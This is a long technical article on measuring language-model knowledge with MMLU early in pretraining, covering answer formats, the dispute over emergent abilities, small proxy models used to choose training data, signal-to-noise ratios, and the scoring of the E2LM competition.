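The first two quantities depend only on the correct option. The other three also depend on the wrong ones. (Accuracy comes directly from the shares in step 3, without the Brier score.)

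The study used five public model families: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. Pythia contributed eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters with eight checkpoints each, while LLM360 contributed 13 checkpoints of a single 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and analysed MMLU's 57 subjects separately. For each question, they calculated how strongly each quantity correlated with training compute across the models in a family.

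On ARC-Challenge, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used the log-likelihood. Taking the exponential preserves order, so it doesn't change rank correlations. Normalising over the options reduced that share to about 40 percent. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The same ordering held in at least 82 percent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that they checked.

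These correlations are for single questions, and the score on a whole test can be steadier. Cloze accuracy on MMLU rose steadily in Madaan and colleagues' runs, even though accuracy is the last step in the chain. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations among wrong options do not average out, because accuracy responds to them nonlinearly. That seems too strong when the fluctuations are independent across thousands of questions, because they should largely cancel in the total. It is right for shifts that affect many questions together, such as a new preference for the letter D.

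### One question at four checkpoints

An invented example shows how the wrong options interfere. The question is which planet orbits closest to the Sun, the format is cloze, and the options are Mercury, Venus, Mars and Jupiter. The first four columns of numbers give the probability of each answer text:

| Checkpoint | Mercury (correct) | Venus | Mars | Jupiter | Mercury's share | Brier score | Accuracy |
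|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1 |

The probability of "Mercury" roughly doubles from each checkpoint to the next. But between the first two, the model also learns that the answer is probably an inner planet, and the probability of "Venus" rises even more. Accuracy therefore drops from 1 to 0 and recovers only at the fourth checkpoint. The Brier score, a continuous metric, also gets worse before it improves. Only the probability of the correct answer and its logarithm improve throughout.

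A model always answers a four-option question correctly if the correct option has more than 0.5 of the probability across the options, and always wrongly if it has less than 0.25. Between those values, the result depends on how the wrong options divide the rest. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a correct option with a probability of 0.4 is chosen if the three wrong options split the remainder equally, but not if one of them gets it all. Models near chance have many questions in or close to this range.

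In the data, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rose together as compute increased, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pattern in OPT, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters. Their task scores improved as the likelihoods of correct and incorrect options gradually separated.

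In the lettered format, a rising answer probability is even weaker evidence of knowledge. Suppose an early checkpoint gives each of the four letters a probability of 0.01 after "Answer:", and a later one gives each 0.24. The correct letter has become 24 times more likely, although the model has learned only that a letter comes next. The correct letter's choice-normalised probability is 0.25 at both checkpoints.

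### The dispute over sudden jumps

The argument about metrics began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' curve. MMLU was one of the paper's examples. Models in the GPT-3 family and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla families scored no better than guessing at around 10²² training FLOPs or below, and far above chance at 3 to 5 × 10²³.

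The rise in scores looked sudden partly because of the gaps in compute between models. The largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times as much compute as the next largest, and the factor was 43 for Gopher and 66 for Chinchilla. A gradual rise within any of those gaps would look like a jump on the plot. Du and colleagues, who had checkpoints every 43 billion tokens, saw the curve bend and then climb gradually.

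Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most such jumps come from the metric. Their simplest case is an answer of L tokens that earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability pᴸ. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score on a five-token answer from 3 to 59 percent. All-or-nothing scoring of multiple-choice questions can also hide gradual progress.

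They supported this by counting the jumps that Wei had annotated in BIG-bench, the large collection of tests from which BIG-bench Lite comes. More than 92 percent appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy. Jumps by Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score. They named small test sets as a second cause, because these can be too small to detect a weak model's slight advantage over chance. They did not deny that real jumps could occur.

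Several parts of this argument apply poorly to lettered MMLU. Each answer is one token, so there is no pᴸ, and the test is long enough to detect an advantage of a point or two. The all-or-nothing scoring of each question still applies, but it produces a jump in the average only if the correct option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same time. Otherwise, the score rises gradually. Symbol binding could make the questions change together, because it affects every lettered question.

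Du and colleagues tested the metric explanation on MMLU directly. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but they argue that this was not progress on the questions. A model that gives each option 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that is always certain of A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. Moving from the second to the first halves the Brier score without any knowledge of the answers. Only a score below 0.75 counts as better than guessing. (MMLU's slightly uneven answer key lowers this baseline to 0.749.)

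They suspect that the same problem affects the LaMDA result. The published Brier scores seem to be divided by the number of options, which would put the guessing baselines for the four tasks between 0.16 and 0.25. Against those baselines, only the largest model beat guessing, and the smaller ones improved smoothly while still scoring worse than guessing.

This objection is convincing for MMLU, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that a threshold remained when they switched to the Brier score. It doesn't rule out the metric explanation for other tasks. For arithmetic with long answers, the pᴸ effect follows mathematically, though partial credit has its own problems. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in their survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

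The 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which has the same first author as the 2023 paper, shifts the explanation from discontinuous scoring to the probabilities of the wrong options. A continuous metric can remove the jump in score when one option overtakes another, but the Brier score still uses each option's normalised share of the probability, and most of the loss of predictability on ARC-Challenge had already occurred at the normalisation step. This is compatible with a loss threshold. Before the threshold, a model may raise the probability of all four letters together, leaving every share near 0.25, and the correct letter's share starts to exceed the others only afterwards.

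Continuous metrics also leave some fluctuations between checkpoints. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that performance on its own suite of tests swung back and forth during pretraining, even when measured as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Scores on ten common datasets, including broad knowledge questions, were stable over the same training, so whether a curve swings depends on the test as well as the metric.

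### Later evidence and its limits

A controlled experiment supports the idea that loss matters more than size. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models learned an artificial task that required recalling earlier parts of a sequence. Larger models acquired the skill after fewer training examples, but in one setting, performance jumped at a held-out loss of about 0.065 for models of every size. In another, the smallest model's performance jumped at a loss about 0.02 higher than for the rest.

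Scores on natural benchmarks are less regular. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that scores on only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the others were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly. The team also compared ten tasks across two studies that shared some training corpora but differed in details such as architecture and question format. MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Proxy models with similar losses could hide a trend in MMLU in the same way.

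Two models with the same loss can also score differently. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text, either alone or with 20 percent English. The two versions had almost the same loss in the new language but differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other version's score never rose sharply. The probabilities from the version without English immediately became worse at separating correct from incorrect answers, but this did not affect accuracy until around step 3,000, when it changed which option ranked first.

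This case seems to fall outside the loss-threshold account's stated conditions, because Du and colleagues made their claim for a fixed corpus and these two versions were trained on different data. Berti and colleagues instead treat it as a direct contradiction of the account. The case does show that a developer cannot conclude from equal loss that two datasets are equally good.

The survey also covers Sun and Wang's analysis of 1,186 models from a public leaderboard, which found no sharp transition on MMLU or five other tests. But such a collection could easily hide one. If each model family starts scoring above chance at a different size, the average over families rises gradually even when every family has a clear threshold. The leaderboard also includes models that were trained further after pretraining, and that training can move the threshold. Averaging over seeds can also hide jumps,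 as the two-cluster results of Zhao and colleagues showed.

Differences in training data make any comparison between model families hard to interpret. LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, but its developers had trained it on more tokens and better-filtered text. INCITE stood out from the other four families in the 2024 study, possibly because its training data contained benchmark questions.

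Studying one model family removes some of these differences, but compute, training tokens and loss still change together during a run. Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes on one corpus, which let them separate the effect of size from that of loss, but not the effect of loss from that of whatever the models learned as it fell. Berti and colleagues rightly call the evidence correlational. To find out which data brings a model above chance sooner, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on different datasets.

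## Small models used to choose training data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained otherwise identical models on 25 corpora, or collections of training text. The models come in 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. Normally a developer trains a large model only on the corpus that did best in small-model tests, so nobody learns whether another would have been better. *DataDecide* includes large models for all 25 corpora, so researchers can count how often small-model results lead to the wrong choice.

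### Decision accuracy

Decision accuracy is the share of corpus pairs that small models put in the same order as large models. Take three corpora with these invented MMLU scores:

| Corpus | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29.1 | 36.0 |
| B | 29.4 | 35.2 |
| C | 28.2 | 33.0 |

The small models correctly rank A and B above C but wrongly rank B above A. They get two of the three pairs right, so their decision accuracy is 67 percent, but a developer who follows them trains on B and loses 0.8 points. If the small models had ranked A first, C second and B third, their decision accuracy would also have been 67 percent, but the developer would have picked the best corpus.

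Twenty-five corpora form 300 pairs. A random ranking gets half of them right on average, and 95 percent of random rankings get between 36 and 64 percent right.

Noise lowers decision accuracy most when corpora are close. With Δ again the true gap and σ the standard deviation between runs, one run on each corpus gives the right order with probability

P(right order) = Φ( Δ / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the average σ from the ten-seed 7B study, a gap of 0.3 points comes out in the right order 83 percent of the time in the cloze format and 65 percent in the lettered format. For models at chance, whose true lettered gap may be zero, the lettered figure can be as low as 50 percent.

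Sampling error matters less here than it does for a single score, because small and large models answer the same questions. If MMLU's questions happen to favor one corpus, they will probably favor it at both sizes. High decision accuracy therefore means that small models can be used to predict which corpus will produce the best MMLU score, which may not be the corpus from which models learn the most.

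### How often the small models were right

The 25 corpora include web collections such as C4, FineWeb and Dolma, and variants that the researchers made by filtering, removing duplicates or mixing. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens for the largest. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora by the average score of three 1-billion-parameter runs on ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, all in the cloze format. The lettered format would have been useless for this ranking because even the largest models used only about a twentieth of the compute at which older models' lettered scores rose above chance.

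On the ten-test average, models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80 percent of the pairs of corpora correctly, and each used about 2 percent of the compute of a target run. Good predictions took far less compute on MMLU and the ARC science questions than on HellaSwag. MMLU was easier to predict because its scores varied little between runs, and ARC Easy because the corpora's scores were far apart. Eight methods that fitted a curve to several model sizes and extrapolated it did no better than ranking the corpora at one size.

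Part of the remaining error comes from the large models. For some corpora, the standard deviation between 1-billion-parameter runs was as high as 2 points on most tests, so the average of three runs is still uncertain by more than a point. When two corpora have close scores, the large-model ranking that is treated as correct is therefore uncertain too.

An 80 percent success rate can also allow a bad final choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) examined what such agreement statistics guarantee about that choice. At 1 billion parameters, the best and worst corpora differ by 7.6 points in average score. A ranking that wrongly puts the worst corpus first but keeps the others in order gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, for a decision accuracy of 92 percent. None of the 13 smaller model sizes exceeds 89 percent, so decision accuracy alone cannot rule out that a developer would pick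 the worst corpus.

That is a worst case and says nothing about how likely such a choice is. But the actual choices were not especially good either. The corpus that the small models ranked first came within one point of the best for only 4 of the 13 sizes. A developer who wants to know what a proxy is worth should look at this loss, which Viola calls regret, as well as at the share of correct pairs. (Anyone who reuses these models should also know that the released checkpoints with 750 million parameters stop at about 41 percent of their planned tokens.)

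### The signal-to-noise ratio

Some tests rank corpora much better than others. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to recognise the good ones without training large models. They used the DataDecide models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and these definitions:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, over models with similar compute

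noise = standard deviation / mean score, over the last n checkpoints of a run

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The two means largely cancel, so the 25 points expected from guessing do not inflate this ratio as they inflated the one in the ten-seed 7B study. But 25 equally good models whose final scores differed only by checkpoint noise would still have a ratio of about 4, because the highest and lowest of 25 random draws from a bell curve are 3.9 standard deviations apart on average. MMLU's ratio at 1 billion parameters is 9.8. The baseline of 4 is rough, since some tests have ratios well below it (BoolQ's is 1.5).

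MMLU and CommonsenseQA show why the noise matters. In one comparison their signals were nearly equal, at 0.054 and 0.056, but noise was 0.004 on MMLU and 0.01 on CommonsenseQA. Scores from 150-million-parameter models ranked 89 percent of corpus pairs correctly on MMLU but only 69 percent on CommonsenseQA.

These scores come from the cloze format. Heineman and colleagues ran multiple-choice tests in both cloze and lettered formats because their models with up to 1 billion parameters scored at chance on lettered questions. MMLU's good signal-to-noise ratio may therefore not carry over to the lettered format at these sizes.

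Developers can measure noise within one run without extra training, but differences between runs are what mislead them. To test whether noise within a run can stand in for noise between runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Across the tests, variation over the final checkpoints correlated with initialisation noise (R² of 0.82) and data-order noise (R² of 0.86). (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.) If a test's score varies a lot between checkpoints, it therefore usually varies a lot between repeated runs too, which makes checkpoint noise a good way to compare tests. But the two kinds of noise may differ in size, so checkpoint noise cannot simply replace σ when calculating how many runs a comparison needs.

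A single bad checkpoint can also distort the estimate. For OLMo 2 7B, a larger model from a later family, MMLU noise over the last 30 checkpoints was 0.023, about four times the value for the 13-billion-parameter version, and the ratio was only 3.4. One outlier probably explains this. When Heineman and colleagues repeatedly drew five of the 30 checkpoints at random, the noise estimate stayed within a loose tolerance 83 percent of the time, compared with about 100 percent for nearly every other test. That 83 percent matches the chance that five draws miss one particular checkpoint, which is 25/30. The outlier would have to differ from the other checkpoints by about an eighth of the score to produce that much noise alone, which looks more like a failed evaluation than ordinary fluctuation.

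Across the tests, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly. The researchers chose their definition of signal from about 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, which slightly inflates the result. The second-best candidate, the standard deviation divided by the mean, did almost as well, so the finding does not depend on that choice.

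The ratio also depends on model size. TriviaQA, where models have to write the answer, has a ratio of 27.9 at 1 billion parameters, almost three times MMLU's. But 150-million-parameter models ordered only 68 percent of the pairs correctly, perhaps because they could answer so few of its questions. A developer should calculate the ratio at the size of the proxy models.

### Keeping 16 of the 57 subjects

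Heineman and colleagues then tried to improve the tests. For MMLU, they calculated the ratio for each subject and built a smaller test by adding subjects one at a time, starting with the highest ratio. The best 16 subjects had a higher ratio than all 57 together, and decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points, or about eight of the 300 pairs.

They suggest that low ratios may reveal bad questions. An earlier audit, MMLU Redux, identified 20 subjects in which at least 5 percent of the questions contain errors. Ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would put about seven there, and would put ten or more there about 8 percent of the time.

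The gain in decision accuracy may be partly an artefact of selection. The paper describes no held-out models, so the same models were apparently used both to choose the subjects and to judge the result. Choosing by ratio is less circular than choosing by decision accuracy, but a subject that happened to separate these 25 corpora cleanly would still score well on both measures. Singling out 16 subjects after plotting every subset size leaves more room for chance to affect the result. A fairer test would choose the subjects with half of the corpora and measure decision accuracy on the other half.

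Removing 41 subjects also changes what the small models predict. Decision accuracy uses the same test at both model sizes, so the small models now predict which corpus will do best on the remaining 16 subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects. If the shorter test leaves out law, a corpus that is good for law loses its advantage, even if the remaining scores are steady.

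*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a newer Olmo family, applies the signal-to-noise ratio more cautiously, to whole tests. Its developers measured noise over the final 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and signal across ten outside models. They dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between the more common and the less common answer, much as a weak model can switch from A to D on lettered MMLU. They also replaced 1,000-question samples with full tests where possible.

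### Averaging checkpoints

A simpler way to reduce noise is to average the scores of a run's last few checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five and used models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion. These are the decision accuracies, in percent, with averaging at both sizes:

| Test and metric | Last checkpoint | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 89.1 | 89.0 |
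| MMLU, bits per byte | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Average of 30 tests, accuracy | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| Average of 30 tests, bits per byte | 68.9 | 71.3 |

MMLU gained almost nothing, presumably because its cloze score barely changes between late checkpoints. The 30-test average, which includes much noisier tests, gained far more.

Averaging also helped to compare unfinished runs. For this, the researchers used an exponential moving average, which updates at every checkpoint:

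new average = w × latest score + (1 − w) × previous average

At almost every point in training, this average predicted the final ranking of the 1-billion-parameter models better than a single checkpoint did, on MMLU and other tests.

But a moving average reacts slowly when the score really changes. Suppose a model's lettered MMLU score jumps from 25 to 35 percent and stays there, and w is 0.1. The average is 26 percent at the first checkpoint after the jump and does not pass 30 until the seventh. It would be just as slow to show a real decline, and it can hide a failed evaluation in a curve that looks normal. Plotting the individual scores along with the average avoids both problems.

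Averaging checkpoints within a run also doesn't remove the noise between runs. A lucky seed may raise the scores of all the late checkpoints in its run. Scores from neighbouring checkpoints are correlated, which limits how much averaging can reduce even the checkpoint noise. The average of five independent scores has 45 percent of the noise of a single score, but if every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the average has 89 percent.

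*AutoData* (2026) describes an automated search for better ways to select training data, in which each proxy model trains on only about 0.42 billion tokens. Because single runs at this scale vary so much, the system trains four models that differ only in seed on every candidate selection. Averaging four independent runs halves the seed noise but takes four times as much compute.

### Replacing accuracy with bits per byte

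The largest improvement in MMLU's ratio came from changing the metric. Bits per byte depends only on the correct answer's text:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes

A lower score is better. If a model gives "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.18, the answer takes 2.47 bits to encode, or 0.165 bits per byte over 15 bytes, counting the leading space. Unlike accuracy, bits per byte improves with every increase in that probability.

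Switching from accuracy to bits per byte raised MMLU's signal-to-noise ratio from 9.8 to 35.9. Decision accuracy with 150-million-parameter models rose from 89 to 92 percent, a gain of nine pairs of corpora, which a single corpus moving nine places in the ranking could produce. Other tests gained more, such as the maths test Minerva MATH, where ranking corpora by accuracy did no better than chance and the switch raised decision accuracy from 51 to 90 percent.

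A much better ratio did not always lead to better decisions:

| Test | Ratio, accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decisions, accuracy (%) | Decisions, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7 | 65.7 |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7 | 62.3 |

BoolQ has the highest ratio of the four, but a random ranking could match its decision accuracy. Low noise makes a difference between two small models repeatable, but it does not ensure that large models will differ in the same direction.

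The two decision accuracies for MMLU also measure different things, because the formula applies the same metric at both sizes. The 89 percent is for predicting which corpus gives higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters, and the 92 percent is for predicting which gives lower bits per byte. This difference mattered on the maths tests, where Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability small models gave the correct answer was almost useless for predicting large models' accuracy. The same probability predicted more than 80 percent of pairs when they ranked the large models by it too.

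The evidence for MMLU is better because Magnusson and colleagues kept cloze accuracy as the result to be predicted and changed only the metric used for the small models. At most small sizes, the probability of the correct answer predicted the final accuracy ranking at least as well as the small models' accuracy did. Metrics of this kind ordered more than 80 percent of dataset pairs correctly on MMLU with 0.01 percent of the target model's compute, about the amount needed to train a model with 10 million parameters.

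### Knowledge or familiar wording

Bits per byte ignores the wrong options, so it keeps much of the predictability that is lost in converting likelihoods to accuracy, but it cannot show whether a model ranks the right answer first. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.18 to the correct answer, "carbon dioxide", and 0.12 to "oxygen", while another assigns them 0.30 and 0.35. The second model has the better bits per byte, 0.116 against 0.165, but gets the question wrong. It may have been trained on more text in which short chemical names follow questions.

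Besides the probability of the correct answer, DataDecide tested the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, as a predictor of the final accuracy ranking. At most small sizes the total predicted the ranking about as well as the correct answer's probability did, even though it does not use the answer key. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total reflects how much text from the test's domain a model has seen. When the small models' compute came within a factor of ten of the target's, accuracy and other metrics that penalise probability on wrong options tended to predict the ranking better than either raw probability, and the raw probabilities sometimes became worse predictors.

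In very small models, bits per byte probably measures familiarity with the subject and its wording more than knowledge of the answers. That can still be useful, because a larger model will often learn more science and law from a corpus that contains more of both, and the small models' accuracy may not show any difference yet. Changing the data to improve the metric is risky, because adding pages written in the style of exam answers would probably lower bits per byte whether or not they contained the facts that MMLU tests.

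Calculating bits per byte for the wrong options as well would help to show whether the model is learning the answers or just getting used to the wording. If wrong answers become likelier as fast as right ones, it is mainly getting used to the wording. As a related safeguard, *AutoData* runs separate searches for two goals, bits per byte on held-out text and an average score over many tests. It reports both results for each selection it finds, which makes it easy to spot data that improves only the measure it was chosen for.

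### Wrong choices without much noise

Later studies have found predictors that need less compute, and also mistakes that reducing benchmark noise would not prevent. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) reused the DataDecide models but replaced the short answers with worked solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B. They measured how often the solution's next token was among a small model's five most probable ones, giving common tokens more weight. With about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, this metric correctly ranked more than 85 percent of the corpus pairs by their average score on ten tests. Ordinary accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target's compute to do as well.

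Patel and colleagues picked this metric from 80 after seeing the results, and no single metric was best in all their experiments. Luck in choosing the metric cannot fully explain the result, because the best of 80 random rankings would average only about 67 percent. But the figure may fall on new corpora, and a metric that favours common tokens could again reward familiarity with a style of writing.

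The way developers train proxy models can also lead to wrong rankings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), a study with more than 20,000 training runs, found that dataset rankings from proxies with ordinary learning rates agreed only moderately with those from the large models, with rank correlations below 0.75. With much smaller learning rates, the correlations exceeded 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy model. These correlations are for loss on held-out text, which doesn't depend on choosing answer letters or separating close options as MMLU does, so a cleaner benchmark would not have corrected the original rankings.

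The best choice sometimes changes with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) used models with 35 million parameters to choose how many times to repeat a limited dataset when training models with 50 million. In all twelve conditions, a curve fitted to the smaller models' losses pointed to the largest number of repetitions. In three of them the curve fitted closely, with an error below 0.0064 nats. Using the 48 repetitions indicated by the curve still raised the larger models' loss by 0.032 to 0.035 nats compared with using 32, a difference at least five times the fitting error. More precise measurements at 35 million parameters would only have made the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Training a few candidates at a second size would have given some warning.

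## A competition to design tests for early training

Most attempts to get less noisy measurements have scored existing tests in new ways. In 2025 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi instead invited anyone to propose a better test. Its competition, E2LM (Early Training Evaluation of Language Models), was part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Entrants had to design a test of scientific knowledge on which small models improve steadily from early in training. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), which TII wrote with the winning teams, describes the outcome.

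### The models and the starting observation

The organisers trained models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, each in a deep version with 32 layers and a wide version with 16. They trained all six on 1 trillion tokens from the same mixture, half educational web pages and the rest mostly code and mathematics. Participants received the checkpoints up to 200 billion tokens. The organisers withheld the later checkpoints, along with another 1-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary web text.

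A submission consisted of 100 to 15,000 questions and a metric for scoring them. To screen out general language tests, the organisers had GPT-4o judge whether each question needed academic knowledge. They also searched for prompts that contained the answer, having found such prompts in 82 percent of SciQ questions. Of the 128 teams that registered, only 12 made valid submissions, for a total of 136.

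The competition began from a comparison of the two MMLU formats. Lettered scores were flat and noisy, and did not rank the models by size. In the cloze format, which the organisers call MMLU-Var, the same models' scores rose smoothly and separated both the sizes and the two architectures. The one exception in the lettered format was the wide 3-billion-parameter model, which began to score clearly above the others at around 180 billion tokens. By then its training had used about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a quarter of the threshold that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted to older models.

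Yagoubi and colleagues also compared the web-only model with its counterpart trained on the scientific mixture. The counterpart scored clearly higher on cloze MMLU, so models this small pick up some academic knowledge within 200 billion tokens. The two models scored about the same on HellaSwag.

### How the organisers scored a test

The total was a weighted sum:

score = 0.5 × signal quality + 0.4 × scientific content + 0.1 × ranking consistency

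Signal quality is the average of two numbers calculated from a model's learning curve. One is monotonicity, here a Spearman rank correlation:

monotonicity = max( 0, 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (n(n² − 1)) )

where n is the number of checkpoints and dⱼ is the difference between checkpoint j's place in training and its place when the checkpoints are sorted by score. A curve that always rises gets 1, as it does with the Kendall correlation that Madaan and colleagues used.

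The other number, autocorrelation, is the average absolute correlation between the curve and copies of itself shifted by one checkpoint, two checkpoints, and so on up to a quarter of the curve's length. It is high for smooth curves and low for random ones. But a curve that falls in a straight line also gets 1, which gives it a signal quality of 0.5, well above the 0.285 that lettered MMLU received.

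Neither number depends on how far the curve rises, or on whether a better model scores higher than a worse one. Take two invented tests and two models, one trained on good data and one on poor data:

| Tokens (billions) | Test 1, good data | Test 1, poor data | Test 2, good data | Test 2, poor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| 100 | 36 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| 150 | 41 | 41 | 29 | 28 |
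| 200 | 45 | 45 | 33 | 29 |

Test 1 has perfect monotonicity but is useless for choosing data. On test 2, the better model leads at every checkpoint, although the dip at 150 billion tokens lowers its monotonicity to 0.8. HellaSwag behaved like test 1, scoring 0.992 for signal quality and zero for scientific content. Its total was still 0.59, compared with 0.36 for lettered MMLU.

The scientific-content component is meant to catch such cases. Yagoubi and colleagues define it as the average score of the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the scientific mixture minus that of the web-only model, or zero if the difference is negative. This formula cannot have produced the published values. On cloze MMLU, both models scored between about 25 and 33 percent, so the difference can be at most about 0.08, but the published value is 0.384. Yagoubi and colleagues call the gap "normalized" but don't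 explain how they normalized it.

Whatever the rescaling was, it seems to have turned very small differences into large scores. MATH got the highest value for scientific content, 0.494, even though these models solved at most about 1 percent of its problems. Lettered MMLU got 0.400, slightly more than the cloze version, although both models' lettered scores stayed between roughly 23 and 26 percent. A gap that small could arise just because the models preferred different letters. Each mixture also had only one run, so the result includes seed noise.

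Ranking consistency is closest to what a developer needs, but it had the smallest weight, so a test that got every later ranking backwards would lose only 0.1 from its total. For each model size, the organisers noted which architecture had the higher average score between 100 and 200 billion tokens, then counted how often it led at later checkpoints, up to 1 trillion tokens. The early leader on cloze MMLU stayed ahead at every later checkpoint for the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter pairs, but at only 51 percent of them for the 1-billion-parameter pair, about what a coin toss would give. The average, 0.837, doesn't show this difference, and three pairs are too few to say much about a test.

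### The placings

TII presents the solutions of three teams, Morai, Shaikespear and Noor, as winners but does not rank them. The NeurIPS programme lists *Early Signals of Scientific Knowledge* and *Do you Know your Dataset?* as winning solutions and *Early-Stage LLM Evaluation* as the best student solution. Their methods match those of Morai, Shaikespear and Noor respectively. The E2LM Competition's website, *From Noise to Knowledge*, listed prizes for first, second and third place and two student awards, so Noor may have won a student award, a main prize or both. Morai's best published total is 0.801 and Shaikespear's is 0.76, which would put Morai ahead if those were the final entries. Noor has no published total.

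### Margins over the wrong options

Morai and Noor both started from cloze MMLU and replaced accuracy with a margin, a measure of how much more probable the correct answer is than the wrong ones. Morai subtracted the average log-probability of the wrong options:

average margin = log P(correct) − (1/3) × Σ log P(wrong option)

Noor subtracted only the highest:

strongest-option margin = log P(correct) − max log P(wrong option)

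If a model becomes more familiar with exam wording and every option becomes ten times as likely, bits per byte would improve but neither margin would change.

The invented question about the planet closest to the Sun shows how the two margins differ. Over four checkpoints, "Mercury" became steadily more probable, but "Venus" overtook it for a while:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Average margin | Strongest-option margin |
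|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.11 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.22 |

The strongest-option margin is positive exactly when the model answers correctly, so it captures accuracy and also measures how close each decision was. It shows "Mercury" catching up between checkpoints 2 and 3, while accuracy stays at 0. But like accuracy, it is sensitive to one strong competitor, and it ends slightly below where it started. The average margin is less affected by that competitor and rises after a small dip. However, it can be high on a question that the model gets wrong, and it changes with the probabilities of options that were never close to being chosen. For example, if the probability of "Jupiter" at checkpoint 4 fell from 0.02 to 0.002, the average margin would rise by 0.77. Morai tried using the maximum or minimum instead and found the average more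 stable in preliminary experiments.

TII concludes that such confidence-based metrics consistently detected gradual learning better than accuracy did. The published totals do not support this. Morai's margin scored 0.72 on the full set of questions, while plain cloze accuracy scored 0.731. Noor found a smoother curve for its margin than for accuracy, but on questions it had selected because their margins rose, which unfairly favors the margin. The idea may still be sound, but a fair comparison would use the same unselected questions for both metrics.

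### Other datasets and a likelihood metric

Shaikespear kept the cloze format and looked for better questions. These are some of the team's results, all with accuracy unless the table gives another metric:

| Test | Signal quality | Scientific content | Ranking consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
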